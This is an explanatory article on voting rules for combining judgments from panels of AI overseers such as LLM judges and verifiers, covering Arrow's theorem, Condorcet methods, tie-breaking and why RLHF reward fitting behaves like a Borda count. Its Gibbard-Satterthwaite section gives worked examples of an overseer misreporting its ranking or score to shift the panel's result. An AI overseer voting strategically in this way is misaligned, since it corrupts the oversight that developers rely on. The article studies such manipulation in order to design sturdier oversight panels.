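# Choosing a voting rule to combine judgments from many AI overseers

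## What is combined when several AI overseers judge the same outputs?

Developers of AI systems often ask several judges to assess what a model produces. These judges, called overseers, may be language models, human raters or a mixture of the two, and together they form a panel. They judge candidate outputs, which may be answers, proposed actions or whole models. Each overseer submits a ballot, and the collection of ballots is a profile. A voting rule maps every possible profile to a winner or to a collective ranking. Social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, dates from the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as covering courts, committees and expert panels as well as electorates, and judgments as well as preferences.

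Suppose that nine overseers rank three answers to a user's question, and the system can send only one of them.

| Number of overseers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Answer A has the most first places, so plurality, which counts only first places, selects A. Yet five of the nine overseers put A last. If the panel compares the answers two at a time, B beats A five to four and C seven to two. The designer's choice of voting rule determines whether A's four first places outweigh its five last places.

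### Where panels vote, and on what ballots

One common task is to pick the best of several samples. A model writes, say, eight solutions to a problem, and the panel selects the one the user sees. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) used approval ballots. Each verifier, a language model prompted to check one aspect of a solution, returned true or false, and the solution with the most approvals won. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) used similar verifiers but had them compare solutions in pairs in an eight-solution knockout tournament. In each match, every verifier picked the better solution on its own aspect, such as logical soundness, or abstained, and the solution with more votes advanced. This method beat approval voting over the same aspects, along with two other baselines, in 14 of 15 combinations of task and generating model. The comparison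 changed both the ballot and the counting rule, so it does not show how much each contributed. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) used a language model to compare every candidate translation with every other, and chose the one with the best balance of wins over losses.

Panels also produce rewards for training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues had two language models score each response from 1 to 5 against a written rubric, then turned the scores into one number for the training algorithm (*Judging the Judges*, 2026). Human raters usually choose between two responses. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues proposed that a jury instead rank the same set of responses, and that an explicit voting rule merge the rankings before training (*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, 2024).

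When the aim is to rank models, the ballots may be full rankings or scores. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), the models rank one another's answers to each question, and a voting rule turns those rankings into a consensus. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three judges' scores.

Deciding whether to release an output requires only a yes or no from each overseer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) collected votes of this kind from language models on whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic. A simple majority works well with two options. The difficulties described below begin when the panel has a third option, such as sending the output back for revision or passing it to a human.

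### Estimating a fact and settling a disagreement

When overseers check the answer to a competition mathematics problem, they are estimating a fact, and disagreement among them is a sign that somebody has made an error. The natural test of a voting rule is then how often it selects the right answer. The Condorcet jury theorem, the best-known argument for majority voting, applies to questions of this kind. Other questions have no right answer, so overseers can disagree without any of them being mistaken, for example about how blunt a reply to a grieving user should be.

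Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction for training on human preferences in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. The standard method fits a reward function to people's comparisons as though they were noisy readings of one truth. Ge and colleagues argue that when people hold different values, it may be better to judge a method by axioms, which are general properties any acceptable rule should have. One axiom is that if every voter prefers output x to output y, the collective ranking should put x above y.

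The purpose also changes what counts as a good ballot. Li and colleagues give the example of a text to which 60% of people assign one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. An overseer who picks the second label is as wrong as one who picks the third when both are compared with the majority label, but is closer when they are compared with the spread of human opinion.

A designer who mistakes one purpose for the other can throw away information. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the plain average of two judges' scores did worse on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, than one trained on the better judge's scores alone (0.307 against 0.338). When they kept the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most from influencing training, the score rose to 0.347. Removing the influence of these responses makes sense if the disagreements were errors. But if one judge valued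 brevity and the other completeness, it would remove the cases where that difference mattered most.

Many panels estimate what is correct and apply preferences in the same vote. Guan and Du let users add an aspect with extra weight, and on mathematics problems they used this to favour concise solutions. Their tournament therefore combines estimates of which solution is correct with a user's taste in length. A medical rubric that covers accuracy, style and safety similarly mixes the two.

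### Condorcet winners and cycles

In the nine-overseer example, B is the Condorcet winner: the output that a majority prefers to each of the others, taken one at a time. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who also discovered that such a winner need not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) illustrates his discovery with three voters, who could just as well be three overseers:

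- Overseer 1 ranks A first, B second, C third.
- Overseer 2 ranks B first, C second, A third.
- Overseer 3 ranks C first, A second, B third.

Overseers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, overseers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and overseers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so whichever answer the panel selects, two of the three overseers prefer some other answer.

Changing two ballots would put the panel of nine in this situation. If the two overseers who rank C first put A second instead of B, then A beats B six to three, B beats C seven to two, and C beats A five to four. The first-place totals stay the same, so the plurality result does not show the change.

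Cycles matter for knockout tournaments because the order of the matches then decides the result, even though the overseers' views stay the same. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B.

Even a single overseer can produce a cycle. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four language models to compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, two at a time. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, depending on the model. But eight summaries contain 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. The four models were small or old by late 2026 standards, so the rates may not hold for stronger judges. Still, a designer who collects pairwise choices cannot assume that each overseer's choices form a ranking.

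### Arrow's theorem

A cycle is a defect of pairwise majority voting, and one might hope that some cleverer rule avoids it at no cost. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that none does. Take a finite panel whose members each submit a ranking, possibly with ties. Arrow's conditions on the rule are these:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule accepts every possible profile of rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
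- **Weak Pareto.** If every overseer ranks x strictly above y, so does the result.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no overseer whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the others submit.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If every overseer orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the result orders x and y the same way in both.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives. This doesn't depend on the number of voters, so it applies to a panel of three as well as to a country.

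The example of the nine overseers shows that plurality violates independence. Plurality places A above B there, by four first places to three. Suppose the two overseers who rank C first move C to the bottom of their ballots. Neither has changed how it ranks A against B, but B now has five first places and wins.

There are several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Most voting rules in use give up independence. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson that a rule that takes rankings and avoids dictators, oligarchies and vetoes must let other alternatives influence the order of x and y. Asking for a single winner instead of a ranking does not help much, because a similar theorem covers that case.

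The problem can also be avoided when some profiles cannot occur. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as "allow", "allow with a warning" and "block", and each overseer's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that they like an option less the further it lies from their ideal. With an odd number of overseers, pairwise majorities then never cycle, and the median overseer's favourite wins. Answers to an open question seldom fit along a line like this. Overseers can also submit grades, which carry more information than rankings. Adding or averaging grades makes sense only if a 4 from one overseer means about the same as a 4 from another.

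Arrow's theorem also doesn't show how often a voting rule runs into problems. It guarantees that some profile causes a problem for any given rule, but such profiles could be very rare.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow assumed that voters report their rankings truthfully. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently asked when a voter can gain by misreporting. A rule is manipulable if, in at least one profile, some overseer can get a winner it prefers by submitting a ranking that differs from its real judgment. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the result exactly. Any rule that takes rankings and selects a single alternative without using chance has at least one of three features: it is manipulable, it is dictatorial (one voter always gets its first choice among the possible outcomes), or it has no more than two possible outcomes.

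For example, under plurality on the panel of nine, an overseer who ranks C first and B second can move B to the top of its ballot, which turns A's four-to-three lead over B into a four-to-four tie. If the rule breaks ties in favour of B, the winner changes from that overseer's last choice to its second. Using approvals or scores doesn't generally prevent this either. The original paper, Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), proves more broadly that, among decision procedures of any form, only trivial ones guarantee every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

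Some voting schemes that use chance are strategy-proof, meaning that no overseer can gain by lying. One draws a single ballot at random and selects its first choice. On the panel of nine, this gives C two chances in nine of winning, although seven overseers prefer B to C. Another draws two outputs at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof scheme based on strict rankings is a random mixture of procedures like these, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or limits the outcome to a fixed pair.

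Restricting the preferences that evaluators can have works better. Conitzer and colleagues consider three evaluators who rate a response 3, 6 and 6. If the rule takes the average, the first evaluator can report 0 and pull the result from 5 to 4, closer to its true rating. The same misreport would leave the median at 6. Misreporting never helps under the median, provided that each evaluator only wants the final rating to be close to its own.

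The theorem does not establish how often an overseer could manipulate the vote, how much it would need to know about the other ballots to do so, or whether it would have any motive to. These are the questions that matter for a panel of AI models, and answering them requires evidence.

### Why the choice depends on the task

No voting rule has every desirable property, so a designer has to decide which properties to give up. The choice can change the winner even among respectable rules. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three alternatives, and Borda count, instant-runoff and ranked pairs each select a different winner.

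It helps that each failure is more likely in some settings than in others. In an example from the same paper, protection against people who vote under several names is vital in an internet poll but pointless in a faculty meeting where members raise their hands. A panel that picks among eight samples from one model will often see near-identical answers, so it needs a rule whose result duplicates cannot distort. If its overseers have no stake in the winner, resistance to manipulation may matter little. At a release gate, wrongly blocking a harmless answer wastes some time, while wrongly passing a dangerous action may do lasting damage, so a rule that suits the panel choosing among samples could be a poor choice there.

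### How a panel differs from an electorate

Most of what researchers know about voting rules comes from elections. The theorems apply fully to panels of AI overseers, but the statistical findings may not, partly because panels are much smaller. In a panel of nine, one changed ballot can reverse a majority.

Small numbers also make ties more likely. If five verifiers each approve or reject eight outputs, every output gets between zero and five approvals, so at least two outputs must share a total, though not necessarily the highest one. Actual tie rates depend on how much the overseers agree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models chose among three labels and tied on 0.4% to 1.1% of items. Nine judges voting at random would tie about 18% of the time. Kohli's judges mostly agreed, and on one dataset they were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items.

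Even if ties are rare, how to break them needs to be decided in advance. On a small panel, the tie-break is part of the voting rule. Kohli broke ties with a fixed computation on the item and its votes, so that anyone could reproduce the result, while Guan and Du broke them at random. Gibbard argued that asking whether a rule is manipulable makes no sense until we know how it breaks ties.

The designer of a panel, unlike a government, picks its voters. Kohli chose nine judges from seven model families so that their errors would vary. *DLawBench* excludes any judge from the same vendor as the model under test. When this leaves two judges, it averages their scores because there is no middle score to take. The designer may also give some overseers more weight. Democratic elections rule this out, but Conitzer and colleagues suggest that unequal weights could be right when some evaluators have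 more experience or when their views are not independent. Unequal weights are easier to defend when the panel is estimating a fact than when it is settling a disagreement about values.

Finally, a panel can easily vote again. Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Guan and Du give each verifier every comparison twice, with the order reversed, and keep the preference only if both replies agree. Otherwise they assign the vote at random. Liu and colleagues also use the probability that a judge gives to each possible score to measure how confident the judge was. But repetition removes only the part of an error that varies between attempts, so a model that misreads a problem in the same way every time will repeat the same wrong vote.

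## How do the main voting rules work, and when do they disagree?

Suppose nine overseers again judge three answers. As before, four rank A first, B second and C third, and the other five put A last. This time, three of the five rank C first and B second, and only two rank B first and C second. B is still the Condorcet winner, since it beats A five to four and C six to three, but it now has the fewest first places. Any of the three answers can win, depending on the voting rule.

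| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Instant-runoff | B goes out, then C 5, A 4 | C |
| Borda count | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |
| Approval, one output each | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Approval, two outputs each | B 9, C 5, A 4 | B |
| Every Condorcet method | B beats A 5–4 and C 6–3 | B |

### Plurality, Borda and other scoring rules

Plurality selects A because the five overseers who put A last split their first places between B and C.

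The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With m outputs, each ballot gives m−1 points to its first choice, m−2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last. The output with the highest total wins. Here B gets two points from each of the two overseers who rank it first and one point from each of the other seven, for a total of 11. A gets two points from each of four overseers and none from the rest, for a total of 8.

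*Voting Methods*, Eric Pacuit's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a second way to calculate the same Borda scores, which is to add up the votes each output receives in its pairwise contests. B gets five votes against A and six against C, which again makes 11. Condorcet's rule also uses pairwise contests, but it depends only on which ones an output wins. An output that wins all its contests narrowly can therefore lose the Borda count to one that wins some of them by a lot.

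Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. No scoring rule can guarantee that the Condorcet winner wins. An earlier version of Pacuit's entry, also titled *Voting Methods*, explains this with an example of Condorcet's own, in which 81 voters rank three candidates:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
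| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B has 39 first places and 31 second places, while A has 31 first places and 39 second places, and each has 11 last places. A rule that awards points by rank can therefore score A above B only if it gives more points for second place than for first.

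The mathematician Donald Saari uses the same example to argue that B should win. Saari sets aside 30 voters, ten for each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, because together they treat the three candidates alike. Three more voters, who rank the candidates ACB, CBA and BAC, cancel in the same way. B wins among the remaining voters, 20 of whom rank the candidates ABC and 28 BAC. The argument's weak point is that the 33 voters Saari sets aside prefer A to B by 21 to 12, so their votes cancel only if we let C's position influence the choice between A and B. Pacuit considers the dispute between Borda and Condorcet unsettled.

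### How an approval threshold changes the result

In approval voting, each overseer marks every output it finds acceptable, and the output with the most marks wins. An overseer's ranking does not determine which outputs it will mark, so on the panel of nine, A, B, or C can win without any overseer changing or misreporting its ranking. A wins if every overseer marks only its first choice, and B wins with all nine marks if every overseer marks its top two. C wins with five marks to A's four if the two overseers who rank B first also mark C and everyone else marks only its first choice.

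The overseers' approval thresholds therefore decide the result. When the overseers are language models, the designer partly sets those thresholds through the prompt. A verifier told to reject a solution with any flaw will approve fewer solutions than one told to check only the final answer. Thresholds also determine how much influence an overseer has. An overseer that approves everything affects the result no more than one that approves nothing, because it adds one approval to every output.

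Requiring every overseer to mark the same number of candidates removes the differences in their thresholds, but the number chosen can decide the winner. The earlier *Voting Methods* takes an example from the political scientist Steven Brams. Two voters rank four candidates ADBC, two rank them BDAC and one ranks them CABD. A is the Condorcet winner. A and B tie if everyone marks one candidate or three, and D wins if everyone marks two. No fixed number makes A the sole winner, although A could win if voters chose their own thresholds.

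### Instant-runoff voting

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) counts first places in rounds. An output with more than half of them wins. Otherwise the rule eliminates the output with the fewest, moves each ballot that ranked it first to that ballot's next remaining choice, and counts again.

On the panel of nine, IRV eliminates B, which has only two first places. Both ballots pass to C, and C beats A five to four. The five overseers who dislike A no longer lose by splitting their first places, as they do under plurality. But IRV eliminates B before any of B's seven second places can count. Without A among the answers, B would have beaten C six to three, so A's presence changes the winner from B to C even though A loses.

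IRV also lacks monotonicity, the property that ranking a winner higher never makes it lose. The earlier *Voting Methods* shows this with 17 voters, who could again be overseers:

| Number of overseers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 5 | C | A | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |

A and B have six first places each and C has five, so IRV eliminates C. All five of C's ballots pass to A, which wins 11 to 6. Now suppose the last two overseers move A from second place to first. A then has eight first places, C has five and B has four, so IRV eliminates B. B's four ballots pass to C, which beats A 9 to 8. A loses because two overseers ranked it higher, and the winner is C, which both of them ranked last.

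Holliday and Pacuit (2020) argue in *Split Cycle* that this matters even if nobody exploits it, because such a rule responds in the wrong way to a pure improvement in a candidate's position even when every voter is sincere. Their objection is particularly strong when a panel produces rewards for training. If a model improved an answer in the eyes of two overseers, the answer could lose as a result, and training would then discourage the improvement.

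Adding overseers to an IRV panel can also perversely make the answer they rank last win. Suppose that two overseers rank the answers ABC, three rank them BCA and four rank them CBA. IRV eliminates A, and B beats C five to four. The designer then adds two overseers who rank the answers ABC, putting C last. A now has four first places, B three and C four, so IRV eliminates B, and C beats A seven to four. Holliday and Pacuit report that Schulze, ranked pairs and Copeland, all defined below, can also fail in this way, whereas plurality, minimax and Split Cycle cannot.

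### What Condorcet methods do with a cycle

A Condorcet method elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The Condorcet methods minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze differ only when the majorities form a cycle (Todd and Volić, 2026, *BallotRank*). Condorcet methods must then decide which majorities to discount, and most use margins to do so. The margin of x over y is the number of overseers who rank x above y, minus the number who rank y above x. A five-to-four majority has a margin of 1.

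- Copeland ignores the size of margins. An output's score is the number of outputs it beats minus the number that beat it. On the panel of nine, B scores 2, C scores 0 and A scores −2.
- Minimax looks at each output's worst defeat, meaning the largest margin by which any other output beats it, and selects the output whose worst defeat is smallest.
- Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest. It accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. The accepted majorities produce a ranking, and its top output wins.
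- Schulze, also known as beat path, looks at chains of majorities. If x beats y and y beats z, there is a path from x to z, and its strength is the smallest margin along the way. Output x defeats z if the strongest path from x to z is stronger than the strongest path back. An output that nothing defeats in this sense wins.
- Split Cycle finds the smallest margin in each cycle and, once it has gone through every cycle, discards all the majorities it has found. The outputs that no remaining majority defeats are the winners.
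- Kemeny considers every possible ranking of the outputs. For each one, it counts how many times an overseer orders some pair the other way, and it selects the ranking with the fewest such disagreements. On the panel of nine, this is B, C, A, with 11 disagreements.

In the cycle from the first section, A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. Minimax selects A, whose only defeat has a margin of 1. Ranked pairs accepts B over C and A over B, then rejects C over A because it would complete the cycle, so A wins. Under Schulze, A's path to C through B has strength 3, while C's path to A has strength 1. Split Cycle discards C's majority over A, and Kemeny's best ranking is A, B, C. All five methods select A by overriding the narrowest majority. Under Copeland, each answer has one win and one loss, so all three tie.

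With three outputs these five methods agree in any cycle, apart from how they break ties. With four or more they can select different winners. Suppose that 13 overseers rank four answers as follows:

| Number of overseers | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | D | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | A | C | D |
| 2 | C | D | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | D | A |

D beats A, A beats C and B beats C, each by nine to four. C beats D by eight to five. A and D each beat B by seven to six. Every answer loses to at least one other.

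Ranked pairs accepts the three largest majorities and then rejects C over D, because it has already placed D above A and A above C. The final ranking is D, A, B, C, so D wins. Kemeny gives the same ranking, which contradicts only one majority. Minimax selects B, whose two defeats each have a margin of 1. Schulze also selects B, because the path from B through C to D has strength 3, while the strongest path from D to B has strength 1. Split Cycle leaves B and D tied, and Copeland leaves A and D tied.

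The argument for D is that a majority prefers it to B. Without B, D would win under minimax and Schulze as well, so adding an answer that loses to D makes D lose under those two rules. Holliday and Pacuit think that a voting method should never allow this. They also doubt that anyone could justify the result to a candidate's supporters when a majority preferred that candidate to the winner. They designed Split Cycle so that one output can defeat another only by beating it head-to-head. Split Cycle produces more ties, because every winner under Schulze or ranked pairs also wins under Split Cycle.

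B comes very close to beating every other answer head-to-head. If just one of the five overseers who rank the answers DABC had put B first, B would have been the Condorcet winner. This is a good reason to prefer B when the panel is estimating a fact, because any ballot may contain an error, but it is a weaker reason when the overseers have different values and have reported them accurately.

Minimax, the simplest of the methods that use margins, can select an answer that loses head-to-head to every other answer. Suppose nine overseers divide evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so that A, B and C beat one another in a circle by six to three. A fourth answer, D, is first for four overseers and last for the other five. D loses to every other answer, but only by five to four. Minimax selects D because its worst defeat is narrower than any other answer's. Holliday and Pacuit criticise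 minimax with a case that has the same margins. None of the other five Condorcet methods can select an answer that loses to all the others.

Condorcet methods disagree with each other only on particular patterns of ballots. Holliday and Pacuit compared Split Cycle with Schulze on 315 sets of ballots from real elections, with 4 to 14,081 voters, and the two methods produced the same winners every time. For most panels, then, the choice of Condorcet method probably matters less than whether to use one instead of plurality, IRV or Borda, which can disagree with Condorcet methods even when there is no cycle.

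### Four criteria

Four properties help to compare the rules. The first is the majority criterion, which requires an output to win if more than half of the overseers rank it first. Borda violates it. If five overseers rank the outputs ABC and four rank them BCA, A has a majority of first places but scores 10 points, while B scores 13. Choosing B is not obviously a mistake, since four overseers rank A last and none rank B last.

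Condorcet consistency, which defines the Condorcet methods, implies the majority criterion, because an output that most overseers rank first beats every other output head-to-head. IRV violated monotonicity with 17 overseers.

A rule is consistent under merging if, whenever two panels judge the same outputs and each selects the same one, the rule also selects that output from their pooled ballots. IRV also violates this criterion. Suppose four members of a seven-member panel rank the outputs ABC and three rank them BAC. A wins with a majority of first places. On a second panel, three overseers rank the outputs ABC, four rank them CBA and two rank them BAC. IRV eliminates B, and A beats C five to four. On the merged panel of 16, A has seven first places, B has five and C has four. IRV eliminates C, its ballots pass to B, and B beats A nine to seven.

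*Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) gives a real example of this. Cathy Giessel won a 2022 Alaska Senate election under IRV, but the ballots can be split into two groups so that Roger Holland wins in each. The paper also cites a theorem by H. Peyton Young that essentially shows that, among reasonable rules based on rankings, only scoring rules are consistent under merging. No scoring rule is Condorcet consistent, so a designer who uses rankings has to choose between the two properties.

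| Rule | Majority | Condorcet | Monotonicity | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| IRV | Yes | No | No | No |
| Borda | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for full rankings |

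Approval ballots are not rankings, so approval's first two entries refer to the rankings behind the approvals. Approval fails the majority criterion because a majority of overseers who share a first choice may also approve another option, which can then receive more approvals. If two panels produce the same full ranking under Kemeny, the merged panel does too, because each ranking's disagreements with the ballots add up across panels. But if the panels agree only on the winner, the merged panel may select a different one.

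IRV looks like the worst rule in the table because it fails three of the four criteria, but the table doesn't show how often each failure occurs. It also leaves out near-duplicate outputs and resistance to manipulation, where IRV does comparatively well. How much weight each criterion deserves also depends on the panel. Merging, for example, hardly matters to a designer who always collects all the ballots in one place.

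### Breaking ties

A tie-break can also change the result in the panel of 13. Under Borda, B and D both score 21 points. IRV first eliminates A, which has no first places, leaving D with five and B and C with four each. C then wins eight to five if the tie-break eliminates B, while D wins seven to six if it eliminates C.

*Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2025) describes two ways to handle a tie for elimination in IRV. The first follows every possible order of elimination and counts each output that wins in at least one order as a winner, which gives a tie between C and D on the panel of 13. The second eliminates all the outputs tied for last place together, which makes D the outright winner. Two developers who both use IRV could therefore get different results from the same ballots.

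Rules that use margins face a similar problem, because a small panel can produce only a few different margins. If nine overseers submit strict rankings, every margin is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. Eight outputs form 28 pairs, so at least six pairs must have the same margin. Ranked pairs then needs a tie-breaking rule to set the order in which those pairs are considered, and that order can change the winner. With an even number of overseers, two outputs can also tie head to head, which cannot happen on an odd panel unless overseers may rank outputs equal or abstain.

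The simplest way to break ties is to use a fixed order. The simulations in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) break ties in favour of the candidate with the lower index. This is harmless when the numbering is arbitrary, but if a developer always lists the current model's answer first and the new model's answer second, the current model will win every tie. A lottery avoids this bias, but the result then varies from run to run unless the developer records the random seed.

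The developer can also consult more overseers. Holliday and Pacuit suggest bringing in additional voters for a runoff between the tied candidates, which is far easier to arrange with language models than with an electorate. Under plurality, IRV, minimax, Schulze and ranked pairs, adding one suitable ballot can make any tied output the sole winner, but one ballot may not be enough under Copeland and Split Cycle. At a release gate, it may be more sensible to ask a human when there is a tie.

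### Judging effort and computing cost

The rules differ in what each overseer must provide and in how much computation it takes to find the winner. With AI overseers, the judging usually takes more computation than finding the winner. In the table, m is the number of outputs.

| Rule | What each overseer supplies | Finding the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | One choice | Count the ballots |
| Approval | A yes or no on each output | Count the approvals |
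| Borda | A ranking, or a choice in every pair | Add up the points |
| IRV | A ranking, or a new choice when its favourite goes out | Up to m−1 rounds of counting |
| Copeland, minimax | A ranking, or a choice in every pair | Compare every pair |
| Schulze, Split Cycle | A ranking, or a choice in every pair | About m³ steps |
| Ranked pairs | A ranking, or a choice in every pair | Fast if the tie-break is fixed |
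| Kemeny | A ranking, or a choice in every pair | Up to m! rankings to check |

An advantage of approval voting is that an overseer can judge each output separately. If a ninth output arrives after the panel has judged eight, each overseer makes only one new judgment. Plurality and the ranking rules require comparisons, and Pacuit warns in the current version of *Voting Methods* that ranking many candidates can be very demanding. A language model can rank eight outputs in reply to one prompt, but the prompt must contain all eight, and their order in it may affect the ranking.

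Pairwise choices keep each prompt short but require many more prompts. Eight outputs make 28 pairs, so each overseer makes 56 judgments if it judges every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position. A panel of nine would then make 504 judgments, compared with 72 for approval voting. An overseer could instead sort the outputs as a computer sorts a list, which takes at most 17 comparisons. But sorting assumes that the overseer's choices are consistent. Gupta and Kumar's individual judges often produced cycles, and such a judge's final ranking would depend on which pairs it happened to compare.

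Todd and Volić point out that voters can supply pairwise choices directly instead of rankings. Copeland, minimax, Schulze, ranked pairs, Split Cycle and Kemeny can use these choices even when an individual overseer's choices form a cycle. Borda can too, by adding up the votes in the pairwise contests. IRV cannot, because a cyclical set of choices may not identify a favourite among the remaining outputs.

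Overseers may also rank only their top few outputs. McCune and Wilson explain that IRV stops counting a ballot once every candidate on it has been eliminated. A few such ballots seldom matter in a large election, but on a panel of nine, a single one can turn a five-to-four result into a tie. Split Cycle accepts incomplete rankings without a change to its definition, while Borda needs an extra convention for how many points an unranked output receives.

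Finding the winner takes little computation for most of these rules. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of candidates, and Split Cycle can use a modified version of it. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (2021) notes that polynomial running times can still be too slow for large-scale data, but for 20 outputs the cube is only 8,000, which requires far less computation than a single call to a language model.

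Kemeny and ranked pairs can be hard to compute. For Kemeny, a computer can check all 40,320 possible rankings of eight outputs almost instantly, but 20 outputs have about 2.4 quintillion. Algorithms that avoid checking every ranking can handle 20, although the worst-case work for every known algorithm grows exponentially with the number of outputs. Ranked pairs is fast if the developer fixes in advance the order in which it considers tied margins. Finding every output that could win under some such order is hard, so Holliday and Pacuit tested ranked pairs with no more than seven candidates.

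## Which voting rules do AI training and evaluation already use?

A developer who combines several overseers' judgments into one score, label or winner has chosen a voting rule, usually without naming it. Conitzer and colleagues describe the standard way of fitting one reward to many people's preferences as an opaque form of aggregation. The table lists the voting rule used in six common training and evaluation steps.

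| Step | Voting rule |
|---|---|
| Fit one score per output to raters' pairwise choices | Borda count |
| Take the majority's choice in each pair, then fit scores | Copeland |
| Hold a round robin and count the contests each output wins | Copeland |
| Average the overseers' scores | Score voting |
| Take the most common of three or more labels | Plurality |
| Nash learning from human feedback | Maximal lotteries, a randomised Condorcet method |

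### Why fitting scores to choices gives Borda

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the share of raters who prefer response x to response y is σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r(x) is the score of x and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of 1 means that about 73% of raters choose the higher-scoring response.

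When raters want different things, there may be no scores that reproduce all their choices, so the fitted scores are a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this compromise ranks the outputs by Borda score.

The proof is short. Suppose raters compare every pair equally often, and let P(x, y) be the share who prefer x to y. The fit minimises the sum, over all ordered pairs, of −P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)). At the minimum the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation for every output x:

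Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ P(x, y), summing over all y other than x.

The right-hand side is the number of votes x receives in its pairwise contests, divided by the number of raters. This is x's Borda score on a different scale. The left-hand side is the total that the fitted scores predict. Adding ½ to both sides is the same as including x's contest with itself on the left, since σ(0) = ½. The left-hand side then becomes f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all outputs y. This function is the same for every x and always increases with t, so a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score.

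Suppose three of five raters rank the outputs ABC and two rank them BCA. Most raters put A first, and it beats each rival by three votes to two. But all five raters rank B above C, so B gets 7 Borda points, while A gets 6 and C gets 2. If we set A's fitted score to 0, B's is about 0.31 and C's is about −1.24.

| Contest | Raters' actual choices | Prediction from fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
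| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit gets each output's total right but gets the winner of the contest between A and B wrong.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this case. They simulated 2,048 choices among three colours, using the same five ballots, and trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. After RLHF, the model named B's colour almost every time. When they left C out, it named A's colour, although the simulated raters' preferences between A and B had not changed.

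Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point, which softens the effect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal trained model, which multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales. Here r is the response's fitted score, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the example, training multiplies B's odds against A by 1.36 when β is 1 and by about 21 when β is 10. A small difference in fitted scores can therefore have a large effect on what users see when the penalty is weak.

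Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the raters' choices without fitting a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO still follows the Borda order, increasing the probabilities of higher-ranked responses more.

### What uneven sampling changes

Real datasets rarely compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that holds when a developer draws both responses in each comparison from any single distribution. The fitted scores then follow a weighted Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers a given response to one drawn from that distribution.

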